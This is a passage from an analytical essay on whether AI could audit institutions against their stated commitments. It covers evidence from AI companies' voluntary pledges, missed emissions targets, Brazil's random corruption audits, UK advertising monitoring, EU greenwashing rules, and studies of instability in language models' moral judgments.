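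Two of the researchers first scored every company on every indicator separately, and they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The final scores gave companies about half of the available points, and two people guessing at that rate would have agreed about half the time, so the researchers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments. For example, companies had promised "empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what that involved. The researchers required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or real authority, and only Google and Inflection passed. That reading is sensible, but the companies never agreed to it. The scores are also old, since they cover only what companies had published by the end of 2024.

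### Which pledges a language model could score

The researchers used Perplexity, an AI search service, to find documents their own search had missed, then read them and awarded the points themselves. Whether a model could take over the scoring depends on the pledge. The table gives a rough breakdown for six pledges.

| Pledge | What a model could judge from public documents | What would test the conduct |
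|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can and can't do | Whether the company published the report | Independent tests of the same model |
| Offer rewards for finding flaws | Whether the terms cover AI systems | Records of reports received, paid and fixed |
| Mark AI-generated images and audio | Whether the company says it does | Generating samples and running the detection tool |
| Have outsiders test models for dangers | Whether the company describes such tests | The testers' own reports |
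| Limit staff access to model weights | Whether the company describes a policy | Access logs and security settings |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Whether the company describes their powers | Cases where a team delayed or changed a launch |

In the first row, the company mostly promised to publish information, so a model can check most of the pledge. It can also catch a company that claims too much. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report security flaws, as one way it was keeping its pledge, but did not say that the bounty covered its AI systems. To find that gap, someone has to read a few pages carefully, which language models can do cheaply.

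A better model would hardly help with the last two rows, because the public record contains at most a description of a policy, and a model can't work out from that who opened a particular file. Someone with access to the logs could find out with a simple database search.

Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores with reasons and references, so researchers could measure how well models do the documentary part by giving them the same documents and criteria and comparing their answers with the published ones. As with election pledges, the models must not have seen the answers, and the researchers should report separately on the 117 cases where the human scorers first disagreed. They might also use several models, since any one model may be scoring the company that developed it.

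The paper recommends that future commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment, and that companies report, perhaps after six months, on what they did about each one. It praises Anthropic for a web page that lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. Such pages would make it much easier for an AI auditor to retrieve evidence and leave companies fewer excuses for not reporting. But the pages would still be the companies' own accounts, so an auditor should report separately whether the company has documented each pledge and whether anyone else has verified it. In this study, eight of the 48 scores on model weights would count as documented, and the scoring verified none of them.

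### Getting evidence of conduct

Outsiders can sometimes test an organisation's conduct directly. According to Lu, 437 volunteers bought identical baskets of groceries through the delivery service Instacart in late 2025, and investigators found that prices for the same item from the same store differed by as much as 23%. AI agents could make such tests cheaper by posing as customers, though a company that recognised them might treat them differently. The method suits promises about how a company treats the public, but it wouldn't reveal how the company treats its warehouse staff.

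A company's own software can also provide evidence. In November 2025, France's equalities regulator ruled that Facebook's system for delivering job advertisements indirectly discriminated by gender, citing differences in who saw ads for particular jobs. The regulator applied the law, but an auditor could use the same figures to test a company's promise to treat men and women equally.

Lu also describes a European bank whose new AI system for credit decisions declined more applications from certain urban postcodes, even after the bank accounted for income and credit history. These areas were poorer and more diverse, and the bank had recently promised regulators that it would support them. An internal monitoring program found the pattern within two weeks. An outsider would have had only the bank's statements about inclusive growth. Lu doesn't name the bank, so the example proves little, but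 it shows how an auditor with inside access could compare a specific promise with thousands of recorded decisions.

Inside access has limits too, because records contain only what people enter in them. Lu's ongoing survey of 533 people who work with AI in four countries suggests that staff often notice problems early but deal with them informally instead of through official channels. An AI system that searched a company's incident log might find it empty and report that the company had no safety concerns, when staff had just stopped writing them down.

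## Does exposing inconsistency change what institutions do?

Exposing an inconsistency can change what an institution does, but mainly when someone with power over the institution acts on it. In Brazil, random audits reduced later corruption in local government by about 8%, mostly because they made prosecution seem more likely. By contrast, most companies that missed their 2020 emissions targets faced no visible consequences. An institution can also resolve an inconsistency by changing its stated commitments instead of its conduct.

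### From detection to changed conduct

The argument for exposure has four steps. An auditor finds that an institution has broken a commitment, and the news reaches the public. Voters, buyers, investors or regulators then penalize the institution, and it changes its conduct to avoid another penalty. An institution that expects an auditor to catch it may also behave better from the start.

A weak step anywhere between detection and penalty limits how many broken commitments lead to a penalty. Suppose auditors detect 80% of broken commitments, journalists report 10% of those, and half of the reports lead to a penalty. Then 4% of broken commitments lead to a penalty. Perfect detection would raise this only to 5%, while doubling the share that journalists report would raise it to 8%. AI mainly improves detection, so its effect depends on the later steps.

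For corporate climate targets, those later steps have worked badly. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. They call a target "disappeared" if the company had not disclosed the outcome by 2021.

| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about it | Received media coverage of it |
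|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

The 88 failures were not hard to detect, because the companies had reported the data to CDP, which runs the largest collection of corporate climate disclosures. But few people heard about them. The researchers found 78 sustainability reports from these companies, and 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. Journalists covered three failures, all at companies that had admitted them.

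Jiang and colleagues found no significant fall in share prices or environmental ratings when companies missed their targets. Media coverage did not become more negative, and shareholders did not submit more environmental proposals. But media sentiment and ratings had both improved when companies announced the targets, so a company could benefit from announcing a target without a detectable penalty for missing it.

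Investors may not have reacted because they didn't know about the missed targets. Journalists covered three of the failures, and two of those, at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, made headlines. Both companies' shares did 4% to 6% worse than expected in the days around the articles, and both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Other news could explain the share performance, and two companies are too few to prove much. But if lack of publicity was the problem, an AI system that published every missed target could help. It would also be fairer than the present arrangement, which exposes only the companies that admit failure.

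### Random audits in Brazil

The strongest evidence that exposure changes conduct comes from Brazil. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing their use of federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent one to two weeks in each place, checking accounts, inspecting building works and hearing complaints. The government published the results online and sent them to the media. Because the choice was random, researchers can compare audited municipalities with others without worrying that auditors had picked the most corrupt ones.

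*Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, by Ferraz and Finan, examined how voters responded to audits in 373 municipalities whose mayors could seek re-election in 2004. It compared municipalities audited before the election with those audited afterwards. On average, the timing made no significant difference to re-election rates. But where auditors had reported two corruption violations, an audit before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points, or 17%. With three violations, the drop was almost 14 points.

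Local radio made the effects larger. In municipalities with one station and two reported violations, the mayor's chance of reelection fell by 11 percentage points. Where there was local radio and auditors found no corruption, it rose by 17 points. Ferraz and Finan conclude that voters had expected some corruption and rewarded mayors who turned out to be cleaner. An auditor who publishes only failures would lose this reward for good conduct.

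Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, then tested whether conduct changed by comparing municipalities in their first audit with others that had been audited before. They found about 8% less corruption in the second group. J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary with later figures, reports a 12.7% reduction where both audits fell within the same mayor's term. Corruption also fell in unaudited municipalities with an audited neighbour, by 7.5% where there was AM radio and 10.4% where there was local television. The researchers found no such effect where there was no local media.

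Mayors' fear of losing an election explained little of this reduction. Avis and colleagues modeled mayors' incentives to separate the possible causes, and attributed 94% of the reduction to other consequences, such as prosecution or a damaged reputation. In the later figures, legal consequences account for nearly 72%. A past audit raised the chance of legal action by about a fifth, from a base of 3%, mainly in municipalities that were the seat of a judicial district.

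The researchers also used the model to simulate other policies. Raising the non-electoral costs of corruption by 5% would reduce corruption by about 20%. Raising the chance that voters detect it by five percentage points would reduce it by 9% among first-term mayors and 1% among second-term mayors. The sizes of the two changes are not directly comparable, and both results depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that better detection achieves little if nobody can punish corruption.

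The audits had limited effects. Auditors found that about 30% of the funds they examined had been diverted, so an 8% reduction left most of the corruption in place. The audits also did not reduce mismanagement, such as misfiled documents. Ferrali and Kim, in *How to reduce bureaucratic corruption?*, studied how the same audits affected bureaucrats and found only one short-run improvement, in management practices, which lasted four years and occurred only in highly corrupt municipalities. Removing a mayor may therefore leave the rest of the institution much as it was. The benefits may also fade. Avis and colleagues cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption in the short term but not in later rounds. Politicians there could predict the audits, whereas Brazil's lottery made them hard to anticipate.

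### What carries over to AI

People did all of this auditing, and they tested mayors against the law, which is a standard imposed on them. Prosecutors can act when a mayor steals public money, but a company or party that breaks a promise has often broken no law. Most consistency audits therefore lack the legal action that produced most of the effect in Brazil.

AI could do some of the auditors' work but not all of it. In one municipality, a firm billed R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million. Software that compared invoices with the cost of similar roads could have flagged the bill. In another municipality, officials used fake receipts to account for R$166,000 of medical supplies. A language model checking those receipts might have missed the fraud, because the key evidence was that the stockroom had no record of the goods.

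A possible advantage of AI is that it could check many more institutions. A Brazilian municipality had, on average, only a 1.3% chance of being audited in any one lottery. Avis and colleagues describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which the audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The announcement raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of procurement involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%. A system that checked every municipality's records could raise the risk much further, provided that officials expected someone to follow up on what it flagged.

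False positives would weaken this deterrent. If a system flags 80% of institutions that break a promise and 10% of those that keep it, keeping the promise greatly reduces the risk of being flagged. If the system instead flags 60% of those that keep it, an institution gains much less by keeping its promise.

### Warning politicians about fact-checkers

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested whether the threat of exposure alone makes politicians more accurate. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (2014), they randomly divided 1,169 legislators from nine US states into three groups before the November 2012 elections. One group received three letters reminding them that PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, operated in their state. The letters described how a bad rating could hurt their reputation and chances of re-election, and included examples of PolitiFact's harshest verdict, "pants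 on fire". A second group received letters that mentioned only a study of politicians' accuracy, and the third received nothing.

PolitiFact or the press questioned the accuracy of five legislators who had received the warning (1.3%) and 22 who had not (2.8%). The warning therefore seems to have cut such criticism by about half. But the numbers are so small that three more cases among the warned legislators would have halved the gap. Nyhan and Reifler used a one-sided test, which checks only for a reduction in criticism, and estimated a 2.8% chance of a gap this large if the warning had no effect. A two-sided test would double that to 5.6%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

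The warned legislators received about as much press coverage as the others, so they don't seem to have kept quiet. But they may have made fewer specific claims, which Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge they did not test. In that case, the letters would have made the legislators vaguer instead of more truthful, and left auditors less to check.

An AI system could send similar warnings to thousands of institutions at almost no cost. But the letters, if they worked, did so during a campaign and in states where a credible fact-checker already operated. A company that received automated warnings every week might soon ignore them. The experiment also measured the accuracy of statements, so it doesn't show that a warning would make anyone keep a promise.

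### When AI does the detecting

The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), uses an AI system called Active Ad Monitoring to collect online ads, pick out those on a chosen topic and flag possible breaches of the advertising rules. Experts then review the flags and decide whether to act. The system scanned nearly 60 million ads in 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the ASA and CAP, the body that writes the rules. It led to 68 formal rulings that year, 23% of the total, according to The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year*. In 2024, it identified 94% of the 33,903 ads that advertisers changed or withdrew, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads in 2024*.

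In 2023, the system found three airline ads that the ASA later ruled against, according to the law firm RPC's *ASA rules against airlines for misleading green claims in paid-for ads*. One, from Etihad, promised "Environmental Advocacy". The ASA found no evidence that Etihad had engaged in any, and the airline agreed to remove the words, according to *Environmental claims continue to be a key focus area for the ASA*, by another law firm, CMS.

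The ASA then used the system to check whether other airlines were following the rulings. *Clearing the air* reports that, among about 140,000 ads from air travel companies, the ASA found only five that broke the new rulings, all from one advertiser, who removed them. This is good evidence of compliance, but the size of the improvement is unknown because the ASA gives no count of such claims before the rulings. The system also looked for claims similar to those in the rulings, so it could have missed a new euphemism.

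For an advertising regulator, the removal of the misleading words is a success because consumers no longer see them. But Etihad could comply without doing any environmental advocacy, and no airline had to change how it flies, so a campaigner who wanted lower emissions would have gained little directly.

Some rules are about wording, so correcting the wording is itself a change in conduct. Social media influencers, for example, must label posts that are advertisements, and adding a label is all that the rule requires. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) found that 35% of influencers' ads complied in 2021 and about 57% in 2025, when it used its AI system to collect the posts. The comparison is rough because the first study covered only Instagram and the second added TikTok. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from monitoring.

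In an earlier Brazilian project, Operação Serenata de Amor, volunteers began examining the expense claims of members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, in 2016. Their software, Rosie, looked for suspicious claims, such as unusually expensive meals, and posted them on Twitter so that the public could question the deputies. Lacking a regulator's powers, the volunteers could embarrass a deputy but could not demand an answer or a repayment. Like the municipal audits, the project checked spending against rules rather than promises. But Rosie examined all the deputies, so its effect on their spending is hard to measure without a comparison group.

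### What legal force adds

A law can penalise a broken promise even when the public takes no interest. The European Union began applying its Directive on Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition on 27 September 2026. The directive bans generic claims such as "environmentally friendly" unless the company can support them. It also bans claims that a product is carbon neutral because the company bought offsets, which pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. According to *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026), the European Commission had cited studies that found more than half of green claims in the EU vague or misleading and 40% completely unsubstantiated.

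The directive also requires a company that advertises a future environmental target to publish a detailed and realistic plan, with deadlines and resources, and to have an independent expert verify it. If the supermarket chain in the earlier example advertised its target of cutting van emissions by 30%, its published plan would give an AI auditor dated milestones to check. Someone would still have to compare the plan with the results, because a verified plan can fail.

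A company that breaks the EU's anti-greenwashing rules may face a fine of 4% of its revenue from the product in the country concerned, or €400,000 on sales of €10 million (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). It may also have to withdraw the product or run advertisements admitting to greenwashing. The burden of proof matters as much as the fine. An outside auditor who finds no evidence for a claim usually can't conclude that it is false, but the directive forbids a company from making a generic green claim it can't support.

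Critics object that the EU demands proof without defining it. The directive was meant to be paired with the Green Claims Directive, which stalled in 2025 over its effect on small businesses. Gros (2026) writes in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies will therefore have "no clear way of proving" that their claims are true. Even a company with good evidence may not know whether a regulator will accept it.

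The objection is strongest for broad claims. To prove that a shampoo is "eco-friendly", a company would have to know which kinds of harm count and how to weigh water use against plastic waste. A claim that the bottle is 80% recycled plastic is much easier to support, because the company can check it against the supplier's records. The directive may therefore push companies towards narrower claims, which would help consumers and auditors. AI can check whether a company has provided evidence, but it can't set the missing standard for how much evidence is enough.

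The directive also leaves out much of the text that AI auditors analyse. It mainly covers companies' claims to consumers, though Belgium and Germany also scrutinise claims made to other businesses. Many systems that detect greenwashing analyse annual and sustainability reports, whose main readers are investors. A company could therefore remove a doubtful promise from its packaging but leave it in its annual report.

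### Writing for machine readers

Companies change how they write when they expect software to read their filings. Cao and colleagues found that companies expecting more machine downloads produced filings that software could process more easily. An increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads that did not appear to be automated had no meaningful link with machine readability, which suggests that companies were adapting their filings to software.

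The change in tone is stronger evidence of deliberate adaptation. Companies with many machine readers cut back on words that the 2011 dictionary classed as negative, but not on those in an older, general-purpose dictionary. They also used fewer words that the 2011 dictionary linked to lawsuits or uncertainty. Their managers sounded more positive and excited on calls with investors, as measured by voice-analysis software.

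A company that replaces a listed word with an unlisted synonym gets a better score from the software, although its business is the same. This works less well on modern language models, which respond to meaning as well as vocabulary. But a company can run its own drafts through the same models and revise them until the result improves. As a second test, the published version of the study uses the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model, and again attributes part of the fall in negative language to machine readers.

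A published scoring method becomes less reliable over time. If an auditor announces that it counts dates and percentages as signs of a serious commitment, companies can add them without changing what they do. *Discourse vs emissions* found widespread similarity in how companies write about climate, which the researchers interpret as imitation. The more alike reports become, the less an auditor can learn about the companies from their wording. Conduct is harder to change than wording, so checks against emissions meters or payment records should stay reliable longer than checks on language.

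### Going silent

An institution can also avoid inconsistency by making no promises, or by no longer mentioning those it made. The Finnish airline Finnair did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set new targets to roughly halve its carbon emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045.

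Jiang and colleagues believe that some of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared had replaced them with more ambitious ones. For the companies among the 320 that had promised to cut total emissions, they calculated from the companies' own data that 63.2% would have missed their targets. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% occurred in 2020.

More pressure doesn't always lead to more openness. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies there may prefer dropping a target to missing it openly. But targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies whose emissions received more media attention. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that companies benefit from staying silent only when nobody remembers the promise. AI could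 help by archiving every target and checking at the deadline what happened to it.

It is uncertain whether AI monitoring encourages *greenhushing*, in which companies stay silent about real environmental efforts for fear of criticism. The ASA's *Environmental claims in travel agent ads* (2025) examined 362,000 ads by major travel agents and found environmental claims in only 319, of which 67% probably broke the rules. The ASA suggests that some companies may be unsure how to make a green claim. But without figures from before the monitoring began, the small number of claims could equally mean that ads about price and sunshine sell more holidays.

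The ASA argues that companies don't have to choose between misleading people and saying nothing. In 2025 it rejected complaints about a Shell ad that mentioned lower-carbon projects, because the ad also made clear that the company was still investing in oil and gas. That is reassuring for companies with good legal advice, but a small firm may still decide that one line about recycled packaging isn't worth the risk.

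Errors by AI that reads disclosures could also lead companies to disclose less. Bertomeu's *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* models investors who rely on AI that sometimes invents information. A company can then hide bad news more easily, because investors can't be sure what its silence means. Investors also give less weight to slightly favourable disclosures, since the AI may have made them up, so companies gain less by publishing them. In the model, companies withhold more as AI reading spreads. More accurate AI should weaken both effects.

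### Checking claims for the companies that make them

Companies can now buy AI that checks their claims before a regulator does. In November 2026, the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte launched Green Claim Navigator, which reviews green claims on a company's websites, packaging, reports and marketing. *Deloitte Launches New Solution to Help Companies Avoid Greenwashing* (Segal, 2026) reports that the tool compares each claim with the relevant regulations and recommends rewrites.

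Such a tool could prevent many misleading claims at far lower cost than enforcement. Whether it makes companies more truthful depends on how they respond to a warning. Suppose a manufacturer describes its packaging as "eco-friendly" and the software flags the claim. If the manufacturer checks its records and writes "made from 80% recycled cardboard", customers learn a fact they could not have learned before. If it writes "packaging with nature in mind", it has removed the phrase that a regulator might search for but left the same impression.

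A useful test of a revised claim is whether it is easier to prove false than the original. When DWS reviewers changed "every" to "most" in a claim about the ESG Engine, they made it safer, but nobody could know whether it was true without finding out how many teams used the tool. Software that only reads the draft can't find that out. It would do more good if it blocked each claim until someone attached evidence, and if it sent failed claims to the managers responsible for the conduct as well as to the marketing department.

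An institution may make its stated commitments more honest without changing its conduct. If a company replaces "we pay all our suppliers fairly" with "we aim to pay our suppliers fairly", the claim is more accurate, but its suppliers are no better off. They benefit only if checking the claim leads the company to discover and fix the underpayment.

### Can ambitious talk improve conduct?

In their 2013 paper on corporate social responsibility (CSR), *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defend some gaps between words and conduct. They argue that announcing an ideal is itself an act, because it shapes how members of an organisation understand what they are supposed to do. An organisation that is trying to improve will naturally describe a better version of itself. Employees and critics can then quote the ideal when managers fall short. If outsiders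 insist that words always match present conduct, organisations will promise only what they already do, and this source of pressure will disappear.

But a promise can also replace action, because it may satisfy the people who were asking for change, so they stop asking. The evidence on 2020 emissions targets supports this worry, since companies gained better ratings and coverage when they announced a target and did not lose them when they missed it. Westphal and Zajac also found that a company's share price could rise after it announced a policy it never carried out.

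A second study by the same researchers suggests when each side is right. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) used a GPT model to find 2,417 announcements of emissions targets in news headlines from 2006 to 2023. Over the five days around an announcement, share prices fell by an average of 0.235% relative to the return expected from market movements. They fell further for companies with a more credible record, such as those that had outsiders check their emissions figures. The researchers attribute this to investors expecting these companies to spend money keeping their promises.

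The companies whose shares fell most later made larger cuts in emissions intensity (emissions relative to company size), so investors seem to have judged well. But among companies whose shares fell, only those that tied executives' pay to ESG measures made significant cuts. This suggests that ambitious talk leads to action more often when managers' pay is at stake. The study can't show that pay caused the cuts, since a board that already planned to reduce emissions might also be more willing to tie pay to ESG measures. Emissions intensity can also fall while a growing company's total emissions rise.

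If an aspiration is influencing an institution's conduct, an auditor should be able to find signs of it before the deadline, such as a budget, a change in executives' pay or early results. If a company has repeated the same ideal for ten years with none of these, an auditor has good reason to doubt the company's commitment to it.

The way an auditor scores ambition also affects what institutions promise next. Suppose one company promises to cut emissions by 50% and achieves 40%, while another promises 10% and achieves it. The first company fails a strict consistency audit and the second passes, although the first made four times the percentage cut. If only the verdicts are public, the first company has a reason to promise 10% next time. Publishing the size of each cut beside the verdict would weaken that incentive without excusing the missed target.

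## Can AI judge consistency without taking a moral side?

An AI auditor can stay close to neutral when it tests a specific promise, because it doesn't have to decide whether the promise was a good one. If the commitment is a vague value, someone has to decide what the words mean. In either case, someone has to choose which commitments to test. In 2025, US officials used ChatGPT to help cancel more than a thousand humanities grants, applying a political standard that neither the agency nor its grantees had adopted.

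### The case for neutrality

A consistency auditor takes the standard from the institution's own words. The SEC did not have to decide whether investors should care about carbon emissions to test DWS's claim that every investment team used its rating tool. People who disagree about whether ESG investing matters could read the same records and agree that not every team had used the tool.

A judge can hold a builder to a contract that specifies a marble staircase without thinking marble is a sensible choice. Philosophers call judging someone by their own commitments *internal criticism*, and it is hard to dismiss. An oil company can reject the values of a campaigner who says it should stop drilling, but that answer doesn't work against someone who shows that the company is drilling where it promised not to.

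Neutrality matters more for an AI auditor than for a human one because a single model may check thousands of institutions. If the model applied its own idea of good conduct, any bias in that idea would affect every audit. Judging each institution by its own stated commitments leaves less room for that bias.

### Where the auditor's values enter

The supermarket chain from the earlier example might say, "We treat our workers fairly," without specifying how to judge fairness. In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described *essentially contested concepts*, such as democracy and social justice, whose proper use people keep disputing with good arguments on several sides. Fairness at work is one of them. An auditor who compares wages with the market rate and another who compares them with the cost of living may reach opposite verdicts on the same payroll, and each can claim to have applied the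 company's own standard.

Commitments can also conflict. A social media company may promise both to protect free expression and to keep its users safe from abuse. If a user posts a cruel but lawful joke about a religion, the company breaks the second promise by leaving the joke up and the first by taking it down. An audit that scores the promises separately will record a failure either way. If the company has published a rule for such cases, the auditor can check whether the company followed it. Without such a rule, any ranking of the two promises comes from the auditor.

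An audit can be slanted even if all its findings are true. Suppose two companies have each kept 90 of 100 commitments. The first company's ten failures all concern the environment, and the second's all concern customers' privacy. An auditor who checks only environmental promises will report ten failures at the first company and none at the second. AI can reduce this problem when it lets an auditor test every commitment, because the auditor then doesn't have to choose which ones to check. An auditor who can't test them all should draw the sample at random, or publish the rule for choosing it before looking at the evidence.

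The hardest objection to answer is that a consistent wrongdoer passes an audit. A factory owner might announce that he will pay the legal minimum, refuse to deal with unions and dismiss anyone who complains, and then do exactly that. A competitor might promise everyone a living wage and pay it to 95% of the staff. The audit would correctly find the first employer consistent and the second inconsistent, but a reader who used those results to pick the better employer would pick the wrong one. An auditor who publishes such results as an "ethics score" encourages that mistake.

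One response is to add a minimum standard that applies whatever an institution has promised, such as a ban on forced labour. This is often a good idea, but the auditor is then imposing a standard, and should report it separately and defend it on moral or legal grounds, because the institution's own commitments don't justify it.

### Is inconsistency wrong in itself?

A neutral auditor also assumes that a gap between words and conduct is worth exposing. Philosophers disagree about how much hypocrisy matters.

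Hypocrisy usually means more than inconsistency, because a hypocrite pretends to have values or virtues that he lacks. A company that sincerely tries to cut its emissions and fails is inconsistent without being hypocritical. Software that compares statements with records can find an inconsistency, but it seldom has good evidence of what managers believed when they spoke.

Some inconsistency is admirable. In a 1974 essay, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to hand over Jim, a runaway slave, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck falls short because his sympathies are better than his principles. Similarly, a hospital might have a written policy of turning away patients who can't pay, but its doctors quietly treat them. A consistency audit would flag the hospital, and the managers could resolve the inconsistency by enforcing the policy.

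The political theorist Judith Shklar argued in *Ordinary Vices* (1984) that cruelty is the worst vice and that liberal societies worry too much about hypocrisy. She noticed that accusations of hypocrisy flourish where people disagree about values. Without some shared idea of what is right, people can't show that an opponent's principles are wrong, but they need only his own words to show that he doesn't live by them. This makes consistency audits look neutral, but Shklar saw a danger in it, because rivals can keep exposing one another's hypocrisy indefinitely without settling anything. Cheap AI audits could make that worse, since any institution that has made enough promises has broken a few, and its opponents could find them in an afternoon.

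Dennis Thompson, who writes on political ethics, shares some of this impatience with attacks on individual politicians. But in his essay "Hypocrisy and Democracy" he treats institutional hypocrisy, a gap between the purposes an institution publicly avows and what it actually does, as more serious. Citizens can hardly hold an agency to account if its real purpose differs from its stated one. His argument supports auditing institutions and suggests that auditors should concentrate on central purposes. For example, whether a food-safety agency mainly protects food companies matters more than whether its director made an awkward remark.

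In *Political Hypocrisy* (2008), David Runciman argues that democratic politics can't do without some hypocrisy, so the useful task is to work out which kinds do harm. He is especially wary of people who deceive themselves about their own hypocrisy or claim to be above it. On this view, merely counting broken commitments is of little use, and customers should be suspicious of a company that sells its audits as free of all value judgments.

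Given these arguments, the auditor has to defend the modest moral claim that institutions should generally do what they lead other people to rely on. The claim is strong when clients paid for a service or voters chose a party because of a promise, and weak when the words were a slogan that nobody relied on. Consistency audits are useful largely because people with very different politics can accept this claim, but an auditor who makes it has still taken a moral position.

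### How an audit can stay closer to neutral

The simplest way to avoid taking a moral side is to test only specific commitments. A promise to cut van emissions by 30% by 2025 needs little interpretation, so the auditor's values have little effect on the result. But institutions often state their most important values vaguely, so an audit limited to dates and percentages might cover a company's recycling targets in detail and leave out how it treats its staff.

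For a vaguer commitment, the auditor can show the result under several interpretations and let the reader choose between them. The table does this for the supermarket's claim to treat workers fairly, using invented results about pay.

| Reading of "fairly" | Result |
|---|---|
| Pays at least the legal minimum | Met |
| Pays as much as nearby competitors for the same job | Met |
| Pays enough to live on in the area | Not met for 40% of staff |
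| Pays men and women equally for the same job | No records, so no verdict |

Readers can use this table whether they think a fair wage depends on the market or on workers' needs. They can agree on what the company pays even though they will disagree about whether it is fair. But the auditor still chose the four readings, and critics might want others, such as one that requires sharing profits or one that treats any wage a worker freely accepts as fair. The auditor can invite critics to propose readings and ask the company which one it intended, preferably before the company sees the results.

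The auditor can also abstain, as Full Fact does when a pledge was ambiguous from the start. If two promises conflict, the auditor can report which one the institution favoured without marking either as broken.

These methods still require judgment, but they let readers see and dispute it. They also depend on the model applying each reading the same way to every institution, and tests of models' moral judgments give some reason to doubt that it will.

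### How stable are models' moral judgments?

In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), an early study of AI models' own consistency, Nunes and colleagues found contradictions between the abstract values that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed and their judgments of concrete situations. Both models are long obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that AI models showed a stronger *omission bias* than a sample of Americans, meaning that the models more often favoured doing nothing over acting. This could matter in an audit, because institutions break many promises by failing to act. A model with a strong omission bias might judge a company that never installed guards on its machines more leniently than one that removed them, even though both endanger their workers. However, the study tested moral dilemmas rather than commitments.

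Cheung and colleagues also found that most models leaned towards answering "no", so their advice reversed when the question was worded the opposite way. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers. They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral views could not be upheld.

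*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The trials used 20 established dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A model with a settled view should give opposite answers when asked whether it approves of an action and whether it opposes it.

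Huang's measure of bias compares two versions of a question, one where answering "yes" endorses a course of action and one where answering "no" does. The bias is *p*₊ − *p*₋, where *p*₊ is how often the model endorses the action in the first version and *p*₋ is how often it does in the second. A model that endorses an action 80% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 40% when it takes a "no" has a bias of +0.4. A model that endorses the action equally often in both versions has a bias of zero.

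Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91. It answered "no" almost every time, whether the question was about approving or opposing an action. Huang traced −0.70 of the bias to the answer word and −0.21 to the order of the options. When the labels were neutral and the order and wording were balanced, the model had no clear tendency to reject actions.

GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning set to "none", had a different fault. Its bias on the yes-or-no test was only −0.08, so an auditor who asked each question both ways would probably have called it reliable. But on the tests with neutral labels, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirmative verdicts, and this bias persisted when Huang changed the labels again.

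The wording affected a model's answers most when the model was close to undecided, and hardly at all when it leaned strongly one way. If audits follow the same pattern, wording should have little effect when a clear promise is checked against clear records, and the most effect in a dispute over what "fair" means. Reasoning reduced Sonnet 4.5's bias by 0.70, and Claude Opus 5 showed only small biases at its highest setting, but newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

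Huang also found a practical remedy, which was to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have a second model record each one, with "no clear commitment" as an option. Two models from different families agreed on 99.3% of these records, and the decisions closely matched the views that the models had expressed on numerical scales. An auditor could do the same and keep the unclear answers as abstentions. Researchers sometimes discard such answers. In the experiments for *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), when ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to choose, the researchers told it to pick one of the options. That makes sense in a comparison with people who had to choose, but in an audit it would produce a verdict that the model had declined to give.

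Irrelevant details about the people involved can also change a judgment. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) describes a test of 550 sentences, each in 27 versions that differed only in gender or pronoun. In the best-performing model, sentences about a single non-binary person were up to 19.6% more likely to receive the verdict "fair". An auditor can guard against this by replacing names and pronouns with neutral labels. The auditor could also test for similar bias by swapping the names of two companies or parties, and should abstain if the verdict changes.

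### Political slant

A model's political leanings could affect how it reads a value such as fairness or inclusion. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. It defines a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. The table gives the average approval from 0 to 1. The last row is for an answer that GPT wrote when told to give each side a short paragraph.

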